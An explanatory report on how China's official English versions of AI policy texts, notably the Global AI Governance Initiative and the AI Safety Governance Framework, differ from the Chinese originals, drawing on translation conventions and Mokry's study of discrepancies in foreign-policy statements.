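# How China's official English versions of AI policy texts differ from the Chinese originals

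## What are the official English versions, and which text counts?

Chinese state bodies publish some of their policy texts on artificial intelligence (AI) in both Chinese and English. The two versions usually run parallel, paragraph for paragraph, but they differ in places. One example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for governing AI worldwide that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Its second point covers supplying AI products and services to other countries. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists three duties for suppliers: to respect the other country's sovereignty, to obey its laws strictly, and to 接受他国法律管辖, literally "accept other countries' legal jurisdiction". The ministry's English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), includes the first two duties but not the third.

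Those eight characters add a little to "strictly abide by their laws", though a translator might have thought them redundant. A company can promise to follow Brazilian law and still dispute that a Brazilian court or regulator has the power to judge whether it did. This comparison comes from setting the two files side by side, not from a published study. It is easy to repeat because both texts have the same eleven points in the same order.

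### Where the two main documents come from

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure and investment programme. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* names the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and AI regulator, as the body that released the text. The *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), time-stamped 13:52 that day, already contain phrases that recur in the full English text, such as "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". The ministry's page with the full English text is dated 20 October. Somebody probably prepared the English alongside the Chinese, although no copy of the Initiative names a translator.

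Other state bodies then circulated the English version. The Chinese Consulate General in Sydney posted it on 25 October under the heading "Full Text". Two days later, China's commerce ministry reprinted the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), crediting the regulator's website. China's ambassador to the United Nations also sent it to the Secretary-General and asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The commerce ministry's copy and the UN copy both lack the jurisdiction clause. China therefore gave other governments the shorter wording, and the omission can't be a slip on a single web page.

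The second document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and measures to address them. It was issued by National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe as China's most influential AI standards body. In the opening paragraph of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 states that one of the document's purposes is to implement the 2023 Initiative. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, describes the Framework as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users.

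The CAC also backs the Framework. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 says it brought together specialist bodies, research institutes and companies to draft the text under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* goes further and describes the yearly updates as the regulator's way of keeping its influence over AI governance.

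TC260 released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, with the English as a separate text. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 as one bilingual PDF with the English at the back, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from SESEC, a European project that posts a standardization expert to China. Version 3.0, of September 2026, has the same layout, with the English on pages 49 to 130. Readers of the two later editions therefore have both languages in one file, while readers of the Initiative have to find the Chinese separately. The English part of 3.0 is much longer than the Chinese part, but Chinese is a compact script, so page counts don't show what a translator added or cut.

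### Official versions, outside translations and press summaries

An official English version comes from the state body that issued the Chinese original, or from another state body acting for it. The foreign ministry's English Initiative and TC260's English Framework are both official. An unofficial translation comes from an outside party, such as a university centre, a newsletter or a foreign government.

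Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an unofficial translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), a guide to the use of AI in government offices. CSET names the translation company and the editor, links to the Chinese source, prints difficult Chinese terms in brackets and explains its choices in notes. The English Initiative has none of these. It reads as a free-standing English statement, and nothing on the page would lead a reader to suspect a missing clause. However, an official version is evidence of what a Chinese state body was willing to put its name to in English, which even an accurate outside translation cannot provide.

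Summaries are easy to confuse with the texts themselves. The foreign ministry spokesperson's remarks of 18 October are official, but they summarize the Initiative's "core components" and omit the entire point about obeying other countries' laws. State media add their own framing. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contrasted the Initiative with American "restrictions and blockade", although neither language version of the Initiative names any country.

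The press even changed the Framework's title. On the day TC260 released its "safety governance" framework, the state news agency Xinhua called it a "security governance" framework in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). Xinhua's reporters seem to have made their own translation from the Chinese, since the principle that TC260 renders as "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety" became "staying accommodative and prudent to ensure safety". The State Council, China's cabinet, carries the Xinhua story on its English website, which makes it look official. In China Daily, Qiu's *Governance framework promotes AI security* (2024) likewise has a "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" ecosystem where TC260's English has "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent". Haynes Boone also put "Security" in the title. Someone searching in English could easily think the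 two titles refer to different documents.

### Which language governs

Treaties in several languages normally contain a clause on which text prevails. The Initiative has no such clause in either language. The tables of contents of Framework 1.0 and 3.0 list no provision on language, and TC260's Chinese preface to 3.0 contains nothing on which text prevails. The explicit warnings come from outsiders. For example, SESEC translated *Understand China’s Administrative Measures for the Adoption of International Standards* (2025), an explainer from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), and added a disclaimer that the Chinese prevails if the versions differ.

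The rules are clearer for binding administrative regulations. Under Article 28 of the State Council's *Regulation Regarding Procedures for the Formulation of Administrative Ordinances* (2001), the authentic text of an administrative regulation is the one published in the State Council Gazette, which is in Chinese. Under Article 36, the State Council's legislative affairs department checks and finalizes official translations. But neither the Initiative nor the Framework is an administrative regulation, so these articles do not apply to them.

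The rules on national standards are a closer analogy, because TC260 is a standards committee. Under SAMR's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), the measures on national standards in force since March 2023, technical committees organize and review the foreign-language versions of standards, but no article specifies which language prevails if they conflict. SESEC's *SAC Revises Rules for Translation of National Standards* describes a draft revision of a related set of rules, under which the Chinese would prevail over any foreign-language version. The Standardization Administration of China opened the draft for comment in July 2026. However, the Framework is not a national standard and does not have the "GB" number that national standards carry.

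The Chinese text is probably the one that counts. This is an inference from Chinese rules, which favour the Chinese text where they address the question at all, and from the layout of the bilingual Frameworks, which put the English at the back, like an appendix. The UN copy of the Initiative has the header "Original: English", which points the other way, but in UN practice that line records the language in which a document arrived and does not make the English the source text. The version on file at the UN in China's name is still the English one, which lacks the jurisdiction clause.

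A court is unlikely to have to choose between the Chinese and English versions, since neither document creates enforceable duties. In practice, officials and companies in China work from the Chinese, so a foreign diplomat who quotes the English to them may be quoting a slightly different commitment.

### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

Much of the trouble with these texts comes from one word, 安全 (anquan). CSET explains in a note to its translation of the CAC guidelines that the word covers both "safety" (protection from accidental harm) and "security" (protection from deliberate harm). CSET's translator used "safety", "security" or "safety and security" in different passages. English has no everyday word with both meanings, so translators have to make a choice that the Chinese drafters did not. That choice affects how foreign readers understand the text, because "AI safety"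 suggests models that malfunction or slip out of human control, while "AI security" suggests hackers, theft and hostile states.

The official English versions of the two main documents translate 安全 differently. The term occurs six times in the Chinese Initiative, and the English version translates it as "security" or "secure" each time and never uses the word "safety". The Framework, which TC260 wrote to implement the Initiative, has "Safety" in its title, and the bilingual table of contents of version 3.0 translates every 安全 in a Chinese heading as "safety". (On the cover, the 安全 in the committee's own name becomes "security" in "Cybersecurity".) These counts also come from a direct reading of the texts. Two documents are too few to tell whether the issuer, the year or the subject explains the difference.

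TC260 does not use "safety" throughout. In the English text of version 1.0, the committee commits to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy that also appears in the Initiative. It uses "security" for supply chains and computing infrastructure, but "safety" for information and content. Section 2.1 is headed "Safety and security risks", using both words as CSET sometimes does. This double rendering is the most faithful option when the context leaves the meaning unclear, but it is also the clumsiest, which may be why TC260 did not repeat it in the other headings.

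The standard translation is sometimes misleading. The Initiative makes 社会安全, the safety or security of society, a precondition for developing AI. The official English version translates this as "social security", which to most English speakers means pensions and benefits. Chinese has a different term for those, 社会保障.

### Three grades of difference

A missing clause and an awkward word choice are not equally serious. The political scientist Sabine Mokry, who compared Chinese foreign policy statements with their official translations, sorts such differences into three grades in China Focus' *What’s Lost in Translation?*:

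- A minor difference changes the wording and leaves the meaning as it was, as when "international situation" becomes "world".
- A difference in degree makes the same meaning stronger or weaker, as when "push forward the establishment of" a community becomes "build" one.
- A substantive difference alters what the text says, as when the UN's place at the core of the "current" global governance system loses the word "current".

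The missing jurisdiction clause is substantive by this measure, because the English version omits a duty that is in the Chinese. Translations of anquan are harder to grade. "Data security" for 数据安全 is at most a minor difference, since that is the ordinary English term. But the Chinese Initiative calls for AI with more 安全性, which the English version translates as "more secure". An English reader could fairly take that as a demand for protection against attackers and miss the demand for fewer accidents.

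## What rules and habits guide Chinese official translation for foreign readers?

Translators of Chinese official texts are expected to use the approved English equivalent of each political term and to write in a way that suits foreign readers, two aims that conflict. Most of what officials and scholars have published on this concerns party documents and diplomatic statements, not AI. But the AI texts come from the same party-state and reuse some of its stock phrases, so their translators probably have the same habits.

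### Who translates

Three institutions handle most of the important texts. One is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Department of Translation and Interpretation, which covers English, French, Spanish and Portuguese for major diplomatic events and documents. The ministry published the English version of the Global AI Governance Initiative, so it probably went through this department. According to Tongji University's *XU Yanan, former ambassador and former Director-General* (2021), a report on a lecture by a past head of the department, its translators need not only good English but also a quick sense of political positions and a keenness to protect national interests.

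A separate body translates party documents. For many years this was the Central Compilation and Translation Bureau, which answered directly to the party's Central Committee. *精准编译文献 讲好中国故事* (2015), by the bureau's term-approval committee, lists leaders' works, party congress documents and papers of the national legislature among the texts the bureau translated into English and at least six other languages. In 2018 the party merged the bureau into its Institute of Party History and Literature.

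The third institution publishes books and magazines for foreigners. Its Chinese short name is still 中国外文局, literally "China foreign-languages bureau", but its English name has changed from China Foreign Languages Publishing Administration or China International Publishing Group to China International Communications Group. Its research arm is the China Academy of Translation. Beijing Review's *Understanding China through Keywords* (2016) describes how the academy selects current Chinese terms and translates them into languages including English and Arabic.

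TC260, the standards committee that issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, is outside all three. Its English may therefore come from people with a technical background and little training in diplomatic translation, but this is a guess based on the committee's position.

### Translation as part of external propaganda

The party-state treats translation for foreign readers as a branch of external propaganda (对外宣传, or waixuan for short), its communication with audiences abroad. Lyhne-Gold's *External Propaganda* traces external propaganda to the party's wartime base at Yan'an, and translation was part of it almost from the start. By May 1938 one of the party's regional bureaus had set up an "international propaganda" committee and a working group to translate the leaders' writings.

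After 1949 the party applied the principle of 内外有别, "distinguish between inside and outside", to its messages at home and abroad. The principle was based on the premise that Chinese and foreign audiences differ fundamentally, so material for foreigners has to fit their cultures, habits and languages to some extent. In a 1990 circular, the Central Committee asked propagandists to also consider the differences among foreign countries.

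The principle was easy to apply when Chinese radio reached only people in China and the foreign-language magazines went abroad. Now anyone can open a ministry's Chinese and English pages side by side. Lyhne-Gold reports that by the 2000s some Chinese communication scholars no longer saw a point in the distinction. A commentary in the party newspaper People's Daily acknowledged that the internet had challenged the principle, but maintained that it would continue to guide China's communication with foreigners.

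Xi Jinping added a different demand in August 2013, when he told propaganda officials to create concepts and expressions that people inside and outside China can both understand. This suggests one vocabulary for both audiences. In the same speech he introduced the slogan "tell China's story well". China Media Project's *Telling China's Story Well* explains the slogan as a call for party media, and even nominally private actors, to strengthen external propaganda. China Media Project (2026) argues that many Western observers still picture the older system, built around central outlets such as Xinhua and China Daily, and have missed Xi's restructuring since 2013. Universities now have external propaganda groups, and provinces and cities have their own "international communication centers". With so many more offices writing in foreign languages, the centre has an obvious reason to want them all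 to use the same terms.

### How a text is checked

The best-documented procedure is the one used for China Keywords, a project that the publishing administration and its academy began in 2014 to explain political terms to foreigners. Cai Lijian and Yang Ping (2018) describe it from the inside in *《中国关键词》英译实践探微*. Cai is a former senior translator at the United Nations, and Yang is the academy's secretary-general. A translator drafted each entry, a foreign expert revised the draft, another person checked the revision, and a final reviewer approved the text. Senior Chinese and foreign specialists then discussed the English entries at dedicated meetings.

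This work is slow, and AI vocabulary changes much faster. A parallel project on traditional cultural terms had ten member bodies, including the foreign ministry, and about 70 experts. It took a year to publish its first 81 terms, Lu Yanxia reports in *中华传统语汇有了权威版本*.

The foreign ministry's daily translations get less attention. *'Translators and traitors'* (Bell 2022), an analysis from an Australian research institute, reports that professional translators in China describe them with the idiom "creating a cart behind closed doors", meaning that no qualified native speaker has reviewed them properly. Bell adds that the ministry takes more care over important statements, which presumably include the Initiative, since Xi announced it in person.

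Checking is uneven partly because there are too few qualified people. Zhou Mingwei, then head of the publishing administration, complained in *着力构建融通中外的话语体系* (2015) of a severe shortage of senior translators able to finalize translations from Chinese. He also blamed many of the difficulties on the people who wrote the Chinese originals. As a model, he cited China's polemics against the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Premier Zhou Enlai put English and Russian translators in the group that drafted the Chinese, and told the drafters to change the Chinese wherever the translators could not make it clear.

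Under that arrangement, a problem in the English leads to a correction in both languages. If translators receive a finished Chinese text that they may not change, they can fix the problem only in the English, and the two versions diverge.

### One approved equivalent for each term

Fixed translations are justified partly on practical grounds, since foreigners may not recognize a slogan if different offices translate it differently. The party's translation bureau began publishing approved terms in 2015, with a first batch of 30 taken from that year's legislative session. It described such terms as fruits of the party's theoretical innovation and said they needed standard translations if foreigners were to understand and accept them. *中国特色话语对外传播与术语翻译标准化* (Wei Xiangqing and Yang Ping, 2019) later defended standardization, drawing on terminology research to argue that common data standards are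 valuable.

The largest collection is the publishing administration's standardized terminology database for Chinese political discourse. It was first released on 1 December 2017, according to Nankai University's *The Term Bank of the Researches on the Localization of Marxism* (2018), although Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China’s translated foreign affairs discourse* dates its launch to late 2018. Nankai contributed a bank of 6,397 Marxist terms, with definitions and bilingual examples. Some entries in the wider database are whole sentences.

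Melbourne Asia Review is the sharpest critic of the database project. It argues that a software term like "desktop" can always be translated as 桌面 because its context never changes, whereas the context of political phrases does change, and different readers need different amounts of explanation. The review also argues that officials treat literal translation as proof of professional and ideological loyalty, so a translator who adds an explanation looks unfaithful. The database's website is only in Chinese, which the review cites as evidence that it serves institutional translators better than foreign readers.

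That last observation is persuasive, though a tool for translators would naturally be in their language. The review's other evidence is weaker. As a sign that standardization has done little for trust, it cites surveys showing record unfavourable views of China during the COVID-19 pandemic. But opinion of China fell then for many reasons, and better English would hardly have reversed the decline.

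Officials have voiced similar doubts. Zhou Mingwei cited the translation of 一带一路, the Belt and Road, as "One Road One Belt". He argued that the four words contained no error but needed another 40 or 80 to explain them. Because the explanation came late, Western media defined the scheme first, as a Chinese Marshall Plan. In the same speech, he also called for an authoritative database of terms.

A Chinese expression often has more than one approved English equivalent. The China Academy of Translation's *重要政治词汇英译研讨会成果发布* (2019) records a meeting at which more than 40 translators from ministries, the press and universities agreed on English versions of 27 difficult expressions. They accepted four versions of Xi's 我将无我，不负人民 (literally "I shall have no self and not let the people down"). Official sources also contradict one another. The table compares renderings from four of them; the comparison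 and the literal glosses come from a direct reading of the texts.

| Chinese term | Literal meaning | Cai and Yang | Another official source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 小康社会 | society of modest comfort | moderately well-off society | Party translation bureau: moderately prosperous society |
| 依法治国 | govern the country according to law | the rule of law | China Academy of Translation: law-based governance |
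| 四个全面 | four comprehensives | Four-Pronged Strategy | Party translation bureau: Four-Pronged Comprehensive Strategy |
| 打铁还需自身硬 | to forge iron, one must be hard oneself | It takes a good blacksmith to make good steel | Terminology database, quoted by Melbourne Asia Review: It takes good iron to make good products |

Xi uses the blacksmith as an image for the party's need to clean up its own ranks. The database version leaves out the blacksmith and makes the saying about raw materials.

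The difference over 依法治国 matters more. Cai and Yang prefer "the rule of law" because English already has the phrase, and because "governing according to law" suggests that China was previously governed in some other way. They answer the objection that the Chinese concept differs from the Western one by saying that every country practises the rule of law differently. However, many English readers take "the rule of law" to mean that the law binds the government itself, so this more natural translation implies a stronger commitment from China than the stiffer "law-based governance".

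### Writing for the foreign reader

The opposite convention also has a long record in Chinese writing on translation. *应高度重视对外翻译问题* (Huang Weifeng, 2007), a critique of a government white paper on ageing, surveys the early literature. It cites a 2000 article by Israel Epstein, Lin Wusun and Shen Suru that applies the principle "distinguish between inside and outside" to translation. Epstein had practised this principle long before the article appeared. He came to China in 1951 to help launch *China Reconstructs*, a magazine for foreign readers.

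Huang Weifeng also quotes the "three closenesses" (三贴近), which Huang Youyi set out in 2004. Under this principle, translators should stay close to the reality of China's development, foreign audiences' need for information about China, and those audiences' habits of thought. The three closenesses predate both China Keywords and the terminology database, although Melbourne Asia Review welcomes them as a recent and mild challenge to standardization. Huang Youyi was deputy director and editor-in-chief of the publishing administration, according to the author note to his *把握翻译新趋势 抓住翻译新机遇*, so the best-known statement of the reader-centred approach comes from the institution that later built the database.

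As written, neither principle permits a translator to change the content. Summarizing the literature, Huang Weifeng allows for differences in style, wording and cultural background and recommends translating by the paragraph instead of the sentence, but says the translation must still reproduce the meaning faithfully. It must also be very precise because the texts are political.

Much of Cai and Yang's advice is about style, but it also covers how China describes itself. They tell translators to break up long chains of parallel verbs and to cut repetition wherever English can do without it. Their version of a speech Xi gave in Bruges in 2014, with four bridges each joining "China and the EU", is much less repetitive. They also discuss a sentence in which China presents itself to the world as a 负责任大国, a "responsible big power". They question whether China needs to call itself a big power and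 conclude that it is best to avoid this in external propaganda. They translate the phrase as "a responsible member of the international community".

This is a substantive difference under Mokry's grades because the English sentence omits the Chinese sentence's claim about China's rank. Cai and Yang give the foreign audience as the reason, though translators seldom explain such choices in public.

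Their revision of a sentence on economic reform makes a similar change without comment. The Chinese aim of "liberating and developing the productive forces", a phrase from Marxist theory, becomes "dismantling the economic straitjacket and unlocking the growth potential". The English is livelier, but readers would no longer recognize it as the language of a Marxist party.

Adaptation can also change how forceful a statement sounds. Bell gives the example of the foreign ministry's account of a July 2022 meeting between the Chinese and Australian foreign ministers. The Chinese text introduces four points with 要坚持, which can mean "must remain committed to" and which the central government often uses when instructing lower levels of government. The English version uses the milder "stick to". A month later, the ministry accused the United States in Chinese of having "wantonly" launched wars in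 the Middle East, but left out the adverb in English. The ministry's English was more forceful in a statement on Taiwan, in which Xi warned that those who play with fire will "perish by it". Bell thinks "get burned" would have been enough.

Bell explains all three by their intended audience. In Bell's account, the softer English was meant to leave room for engagement with Australia or to sound reasonable to foreigners, and the stronger English was meant to deter Washington. Each explanation is plausible, but the theory is hard to test because it accounts equally well for softer and stronger English. Bell also infers the motives from the timing of the statements, without testimony from the translators, and accepts that 要坚持 is ambiguous enough to allow the milder reading.

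### Three terms over time

For years, the party called its main development goal 小康社会, translated as "moderately prosperous society". Cai and Yang prefer "well-off" to "moderately prosperous" on linguistic grounds. They argue that "prosperous" describes a society that is doing well and has good prospects, so "moderately prosperous" suggests one that is not doing very well, and foreigners would wonder why a booming economy was aiming for that. The Chinese term refers to a level that a society has reached, which researchers from 12 government departments defined in 1991 with 16 indicators, such as income per person.

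They lost the argument because the party's translation bureau had already approved "moderately prosperous". A bilingual list from the Beijing Municipal Government offers variants such as "to achieve moderate prosperity in all respects", and a Chinese interpreter used the standard phrase at the tense talks with American officials in Alaska in 2021. Once a translation has appeared in party congress reports and leaders' speeches, it is hard to replace with a better one because the earlier documents all use it.

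Approved terms sometimes change, especially when the old one sounds bad abroad. The first official English for 命运共同体 was "a community of common destiny". Cai and Yang found "destiny" fatalistic and proposed "a community with a shared future". China's delegation to the UN adopted the new phrase and asked the UN's interpreters to use it. It now appears in the English version of the Global AI Governance Initiative, though the Chinese term has not changed.

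The Chinese government used to translate 宣传 (xuanchuan) as "propaganda", but Melbourne Asia Review notes that it stopped because of the word's negative connotations in English. "Publicity" became the usual replacement. This is a euphemism when it refers to the party's propaganda apparatus, since "publicity" suggests advertising more than political persuasion. But 宣传 is a broader and more neutral word than "propaganda", and no single English equivalent suits all its uses. The white paper that Huang Weifeng examined uses it for informing people about laws on old age, and "publicizing" is the right translation there.

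### What each convention predicts

If a translator follows the rule of fixed equivalents, the English should match the Chinese clause by clause. It will keep the repetitions and sound stiff, and its mistakes will come from words that match in the dictionary but are used differently, such as "social security" for 社会安全 in the Initiative. A translator who writes for the foreign reader will produce smoother English with fewer clauses, and its differences from the Chinese will be omissions, mergers and replacements.

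The two can occur in the same document, or even in the same list of approved terms. One of the 27 expressions from the 2019 meeting is a sentence about tax cuts. In the Chinese, the cuts are meant to "release water to raise fish" (leave businesses enough money to grow), strengthen the economy's staying power, and take account of fiscal sustainability. The agreed English, "These tax cuts aim at accommodating the interests of companies," omits the second and third aims. More than 40 professionals had met to settle these translations, and it is hard to see what diplomatic advantage China would gain from hiding its concern for fiscal sustainability.

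The English version of the Initiative omits the jurisdiction clause, which also looks like adaptation because a literal translation would have kept it. But the text alone doesn't show whether a translator cut the clause as repetition or an official removed it for political reasons.

Some differences come from neither convention. The Chinese white paper on ageing describes what the government had done to involve charities and companies in helping poor old people. The official English begins "China should give full play to the role of all social sectors", which turns a report of past work into a recommendation. Huang Weifeng treats this as a translator's misreading, one of dozens of faults in a document on the central government's website.

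## How often do official translations differ, and how can a reader check?

More than half of the official English versions of Chinese foreign policy statements differ somewhere from the Chinese, according to the most systematic count so far. The political scientist Sabine Mokry, who sorts such differences into minor, in degree and substantive, published the count in the journal *Foreign Policy Analysis* in 2022. It includes no AI texts, but it gives some idea of how common differences are, which a reader needs to know before treating one missing clause as significant.

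### What Mokry compared

Mokry collected 91 speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019, according to her China Focus article on the study. She selected passages on the Chinese government's view of the world, its foreign policy goals and its means of reaching them. She then compared these passages with the official English and graded each difference.

Almost half of the documents had at least one substantive difference or difference in degree. Only slightly more had any difference at all, so few documents had only minor differences.

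Mokry also asked whether each difference changed the intentions that China signals. She found that 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences in degree did. In 70% of the substantive differences, the Chinese version signalled more ambitions that conflict with existing international norms and rules than the English version did.

One of Mokry's examples is the report to the Communist Party's 19th Congress in 2017. By her reading, the Chinese states that the government intends to accelerate the transformation of the global governance system. In the English, China has "encouraged the evolution" of that system. "Evolution" suggests gradual change that might have happened anyway, and the past tense presents a plan as something already done.

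Other examples are plain omissions. The Chinese text of Xi Jinping's speech at the 2016 G20 summit describes the problems in the international environment in detail, and the English leaves this description out. The Chinese text of a 2015 speech at a summit with Latin American countries describes at length how developing countries have gained strength and changed the distribution of power, and the English omits these details too. At the UN General Assembly in 2014, the difference was much smaller. The Chinese text calls on others to follow the "spirit of the UN Charter", while the English refers to the Charter itself. Even that could matter, because a government can claim to follow the spirit of a treaty while disputing what its articles require.

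Mokry finds a different pattern in each of the two more serious grades. In the differences in degree, the Chinese text tends to use stronger verbs for China's own initiatives and to put more emphasis on China's role in solving global problems, especially conflicts. In the substantive differences, the Chinese text tends to be more detailed, describing more threats, giving more specifics of Chinese proposals, and naming areas of cooperation and regional mechanisms that the English omits.

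This extra detail makes the 70% figure harder to interpret. When the English leaves out a passage, the Chinese version automatically expresses more of whatever the passage was about. Mokry chose passages on China's world view and goals, where criticism of the existing order is common, so even a translator who cut only for length would often remove some of that criticism. To show that translators single out criticism, a study would also have to count how often they keep it. The figure also depends on judgement. The lines about developing countries in the 2015 speech, for example, could count as an ambition against existing norms or as an ordinary observation about world politics.

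### Which documents differ most

Reports to the Party Congress differ most. CSIS's *Translation Tag*, a glossary note from an American think tank, describes such a report as arguably the most authoritative document in the Chinese system, because it sets out the party's position on all major policy issues. Mokry found differences in every one, with an average of three differences in degree per report. But the congress meets only every five years, so "every one" can mean at most two reports, those of 2012 and 2017. (Mokry gives the period as 2013 to 2019, but her description of the trends starts in 2012.)

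Most policy papers and most domestic speeches by the party's general secretary and the foreign ministers contain no differences. Xi's domestic speeches contain no differences in degree. In the remaining documents, Mokry found about one difference in degree for every two texts.

The result for domestic speeches is surprising, because that is where we would most expect changes if official translations existed mainly to hide what leaders tell a Chinese audience. One possible explanation is that officials translate only the domestic speeches they are happy for foreigners to read, but Mokry's article does not test this.

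Mokry also distinguishes strategic policymaking, which covers broad, long-term aims, from policy planning, where statements respond to a more immediate situation. Substantive differences are far more prominent at the strategic level, and minor ones at the planning level. It is hard to predict which kind to expect in the Global AI Governance Initiative, because it resembles the strategic texts as a statement of broad principles announced by Xi, but its form is closer to a policy paper.

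Documents averaged two minor differences each in 2013 and hardly any by 2019, so translators may have become more careful or more literal. Substantive differences increased until 2014, fell until 2017 and rose sharply in 2019. There were few differences in degree except in 2012 and around 2017. Party congresses were held in those years, so the peaks may reflect the congress reports rather than a change in translation practice. With 91 documents over about seven years, a few unusual texts can easily move a yearly average.

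### What the study leaves open

Mokry did not study why the versions differ, and she calls this the most important question for further research. She cites Wang Naosheng, a foreign ministry translator, who wrote that fidelity is the basic requirement and that translators repeatedly weigh every word. If that is true of most official texts, few of the differences are accidents. But Bell describes daily ministry translations that no qualified native speaker has properly reviewed, which suggests that some differences are accidental.

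The grading is also open to dispute. The China Focus article mentions no second coder, the usual way to check whether two people would grade the same passages alike. Someone else might well call the missing "spirit" of the UN Charter a minor difference. But other researchers can regrade the statements, because Mokry's *Replication Data for: What is lost in translation?* is public and contains the selected statements and an overview of the differences.

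The study ends in 2019, four years before the Initiative. Substantive differences rose sharply in that last year, so it is risky to apply the figures to later years. Mokry's later work, *Between Orchestration and Cacophony*, covers a different subject, how various actors shape China's foreign policy rhetoric. No comparable count seems to exist for statements issued since 2019, or for AI texts of any date.

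### How to check a text

Mokry recommends comparing the two versions of a document before doing any in-depth analysis of it. A reader can do this in five steps, which combine her grades with precautions suggested by other cases:

1. Find the issuing body's own copy in each language.
2. Line up the two texts clause by clause.
3. Translate the Chinese independently, before looking at the official English.
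4. Grade each difference as minor, in degree or substantive.
5. Rule out the possibility that the two versions come from different drafts.

The first step is easy to get wrong because Chinese government websites also carry news reports. In January 2025, the State Council's English site posted Xinhua's *China, U.S. should find right way to get along in new era* (2025), about a phone call between Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi and the American secretary of state. Xinhua reports Wang as saying that relations have "ushered in a new important node", while the foreign ministry's own English version has "a new important juncture". A reader who found only Xinhua's report might wrongly attribute its clumsy phrase to the ministry's translators.

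Aligning the clauses is tedious but simple, and is best done in both directions because the English sometimes contains more than the Chinese. On 14 January 2025, for example, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs criticized American export controls on AI. In Chinese, he accused Washington of sorting countries into grades (三六九等) and by how close they are to it (远近亲疏). The ministry's English version adds that countries that are "close" get access and "the rest" do not. Bell advises caution with translations that are regularly much more specific than Western diplomatic statements, since the translator may have disliked the vagueness of the original. This addition is probably harmless because it spells out the policy that the spokesperson was attacking.

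An independent translation can also be wrong. In *Translation Matters*, Johnston examines a 2020 report by the US State Department's policy planning staff. The report quoted a 2013 speech by Xi, translating one line as describing a future where China would "win the initiative and have the dominant position". The department took this as evidence that China seeks global hegemony, and some commentators cited the line as settling the debate over China's intentions.

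The Chinese phrase 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来 literally means "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". Johnston, who teaches international relations at Harvard, points out that the Chinese punctuation marks a plain list, which ends with "the future" and doesn't build up to dominance. The word 优势 can mean a dominant position, but it is also the ordinary word for an advantage, as in "competitive advantage". Chinese publications use the slogan for topics such as high technology in Hunan province, the development of the city of Hohhot and the education of students. Johnston found 24 texts with the phrase on the website of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Their subjects ranged from lazy young cadres to COVID-19.

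The official English version of an earlier party congress report used the phrase "gain initiative and advantages to win the future", which was more accurate than the American government's translation. Johnston wants experts to consult one another routinely on such phrases. Looking up how the same words appear elsewhere is an easy first check.

Sometimes the Chinese supports more than one English translation. A comment on *Diplo speak* (2025), a Language Log post by the China scholar Victor Mair, quotes The Economist on Xi's vow that China will become a "leading power". Chinese has no articles, so a translator must choose between "a leading power" and "the leading power". Chinese state media use "a" and many Westerners use "the", but neither group has added or removed anything. AI terms can be just as hard to settle. The same Economist article reports that experts from the Brookings Institution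 and Tsinghua University spent years on a shared AI glossary and agreed on only 25 of more than 100 proposed terms.

The last step is the hardest to complete using public texts. Bell reports that the ministry's English is often based on an edited paraphrase of what was said. Speeches carry an extra risk because a translator may work from an advance copy while someone is still changing the Chinese. This could explain the passage missing from the 2016 G20 speech. A reader can compare the dates of the two texts and check whether other official copies have the same gap. If every English copy lacks a passage, as with the jurisdiction clause in the Initiative, the gap isn't a mistake on just one page, but all the copies could still come from one early draft.

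### A worked example

One of Mokry's examples shows how the steps work on a single phrase. The Chinese report to the 19th Party Congress has 推动构建人类命运共同体, which Mokry translates as "push forward the establishment of a community of shared future for mankind". The official English is "build a community with a shared future for mankind".

A reader can start by finding the party's official text in each language. The party's translation bureau handled congress documents at the time, so an official English version exists and the reader doesn't have to rely on press summaries.

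构建 means "build" or "construct", 人类 means "mankind", and 命运共同体 literally means "community of common destiny". The English translates all three, using the approved "shared future" for "common destiny". It omits only 推动, which means "push forward" or "promote".

An independent, literal translation uses two verbs where the official English uses one, which confirms that 推动 adds meaning. Mokry classifies its omission as a difference in degree. The aim is the same in both versions, and only China's relation to it changes.

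It is less clear which version is stronger. "Push forward" sounds more energetic, which fits Mokry's finding that the Chinese tends to use stronger verbs for China's initiatives. But "push forward the building of" something is less direct than "build" it, because it leaves room for others to do the building. On that reading, the English is bolder. The difference may also be minor, since Chinese official prose often puts one verb in front of another in this way, and Cai and Yang, the translators who described the work on China Keywords, advise breaking up long chains of verbs in English.

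The translators probably didn't work from a different draft, because the rest of the clause matches. A reader can learn more by searching the rest of the report for the same Chinese phrase. If the English has "promote the building of" in some places and "build" in others, the translators probably chose whichever suited the rhythm of the sentence. If the English always omits 推动 ("promote"), they may have been following a rule.

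### Can machine translation do the work?

Mokry tested whether readers who don't know Chinese could do the comparison themselves. She put the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL and compared the results with the official English. Both tools' translations showed every difference in degree that she had found. Google Translate's showed 94.7% of the substantive differences, and DeepL's showed 97.4%.

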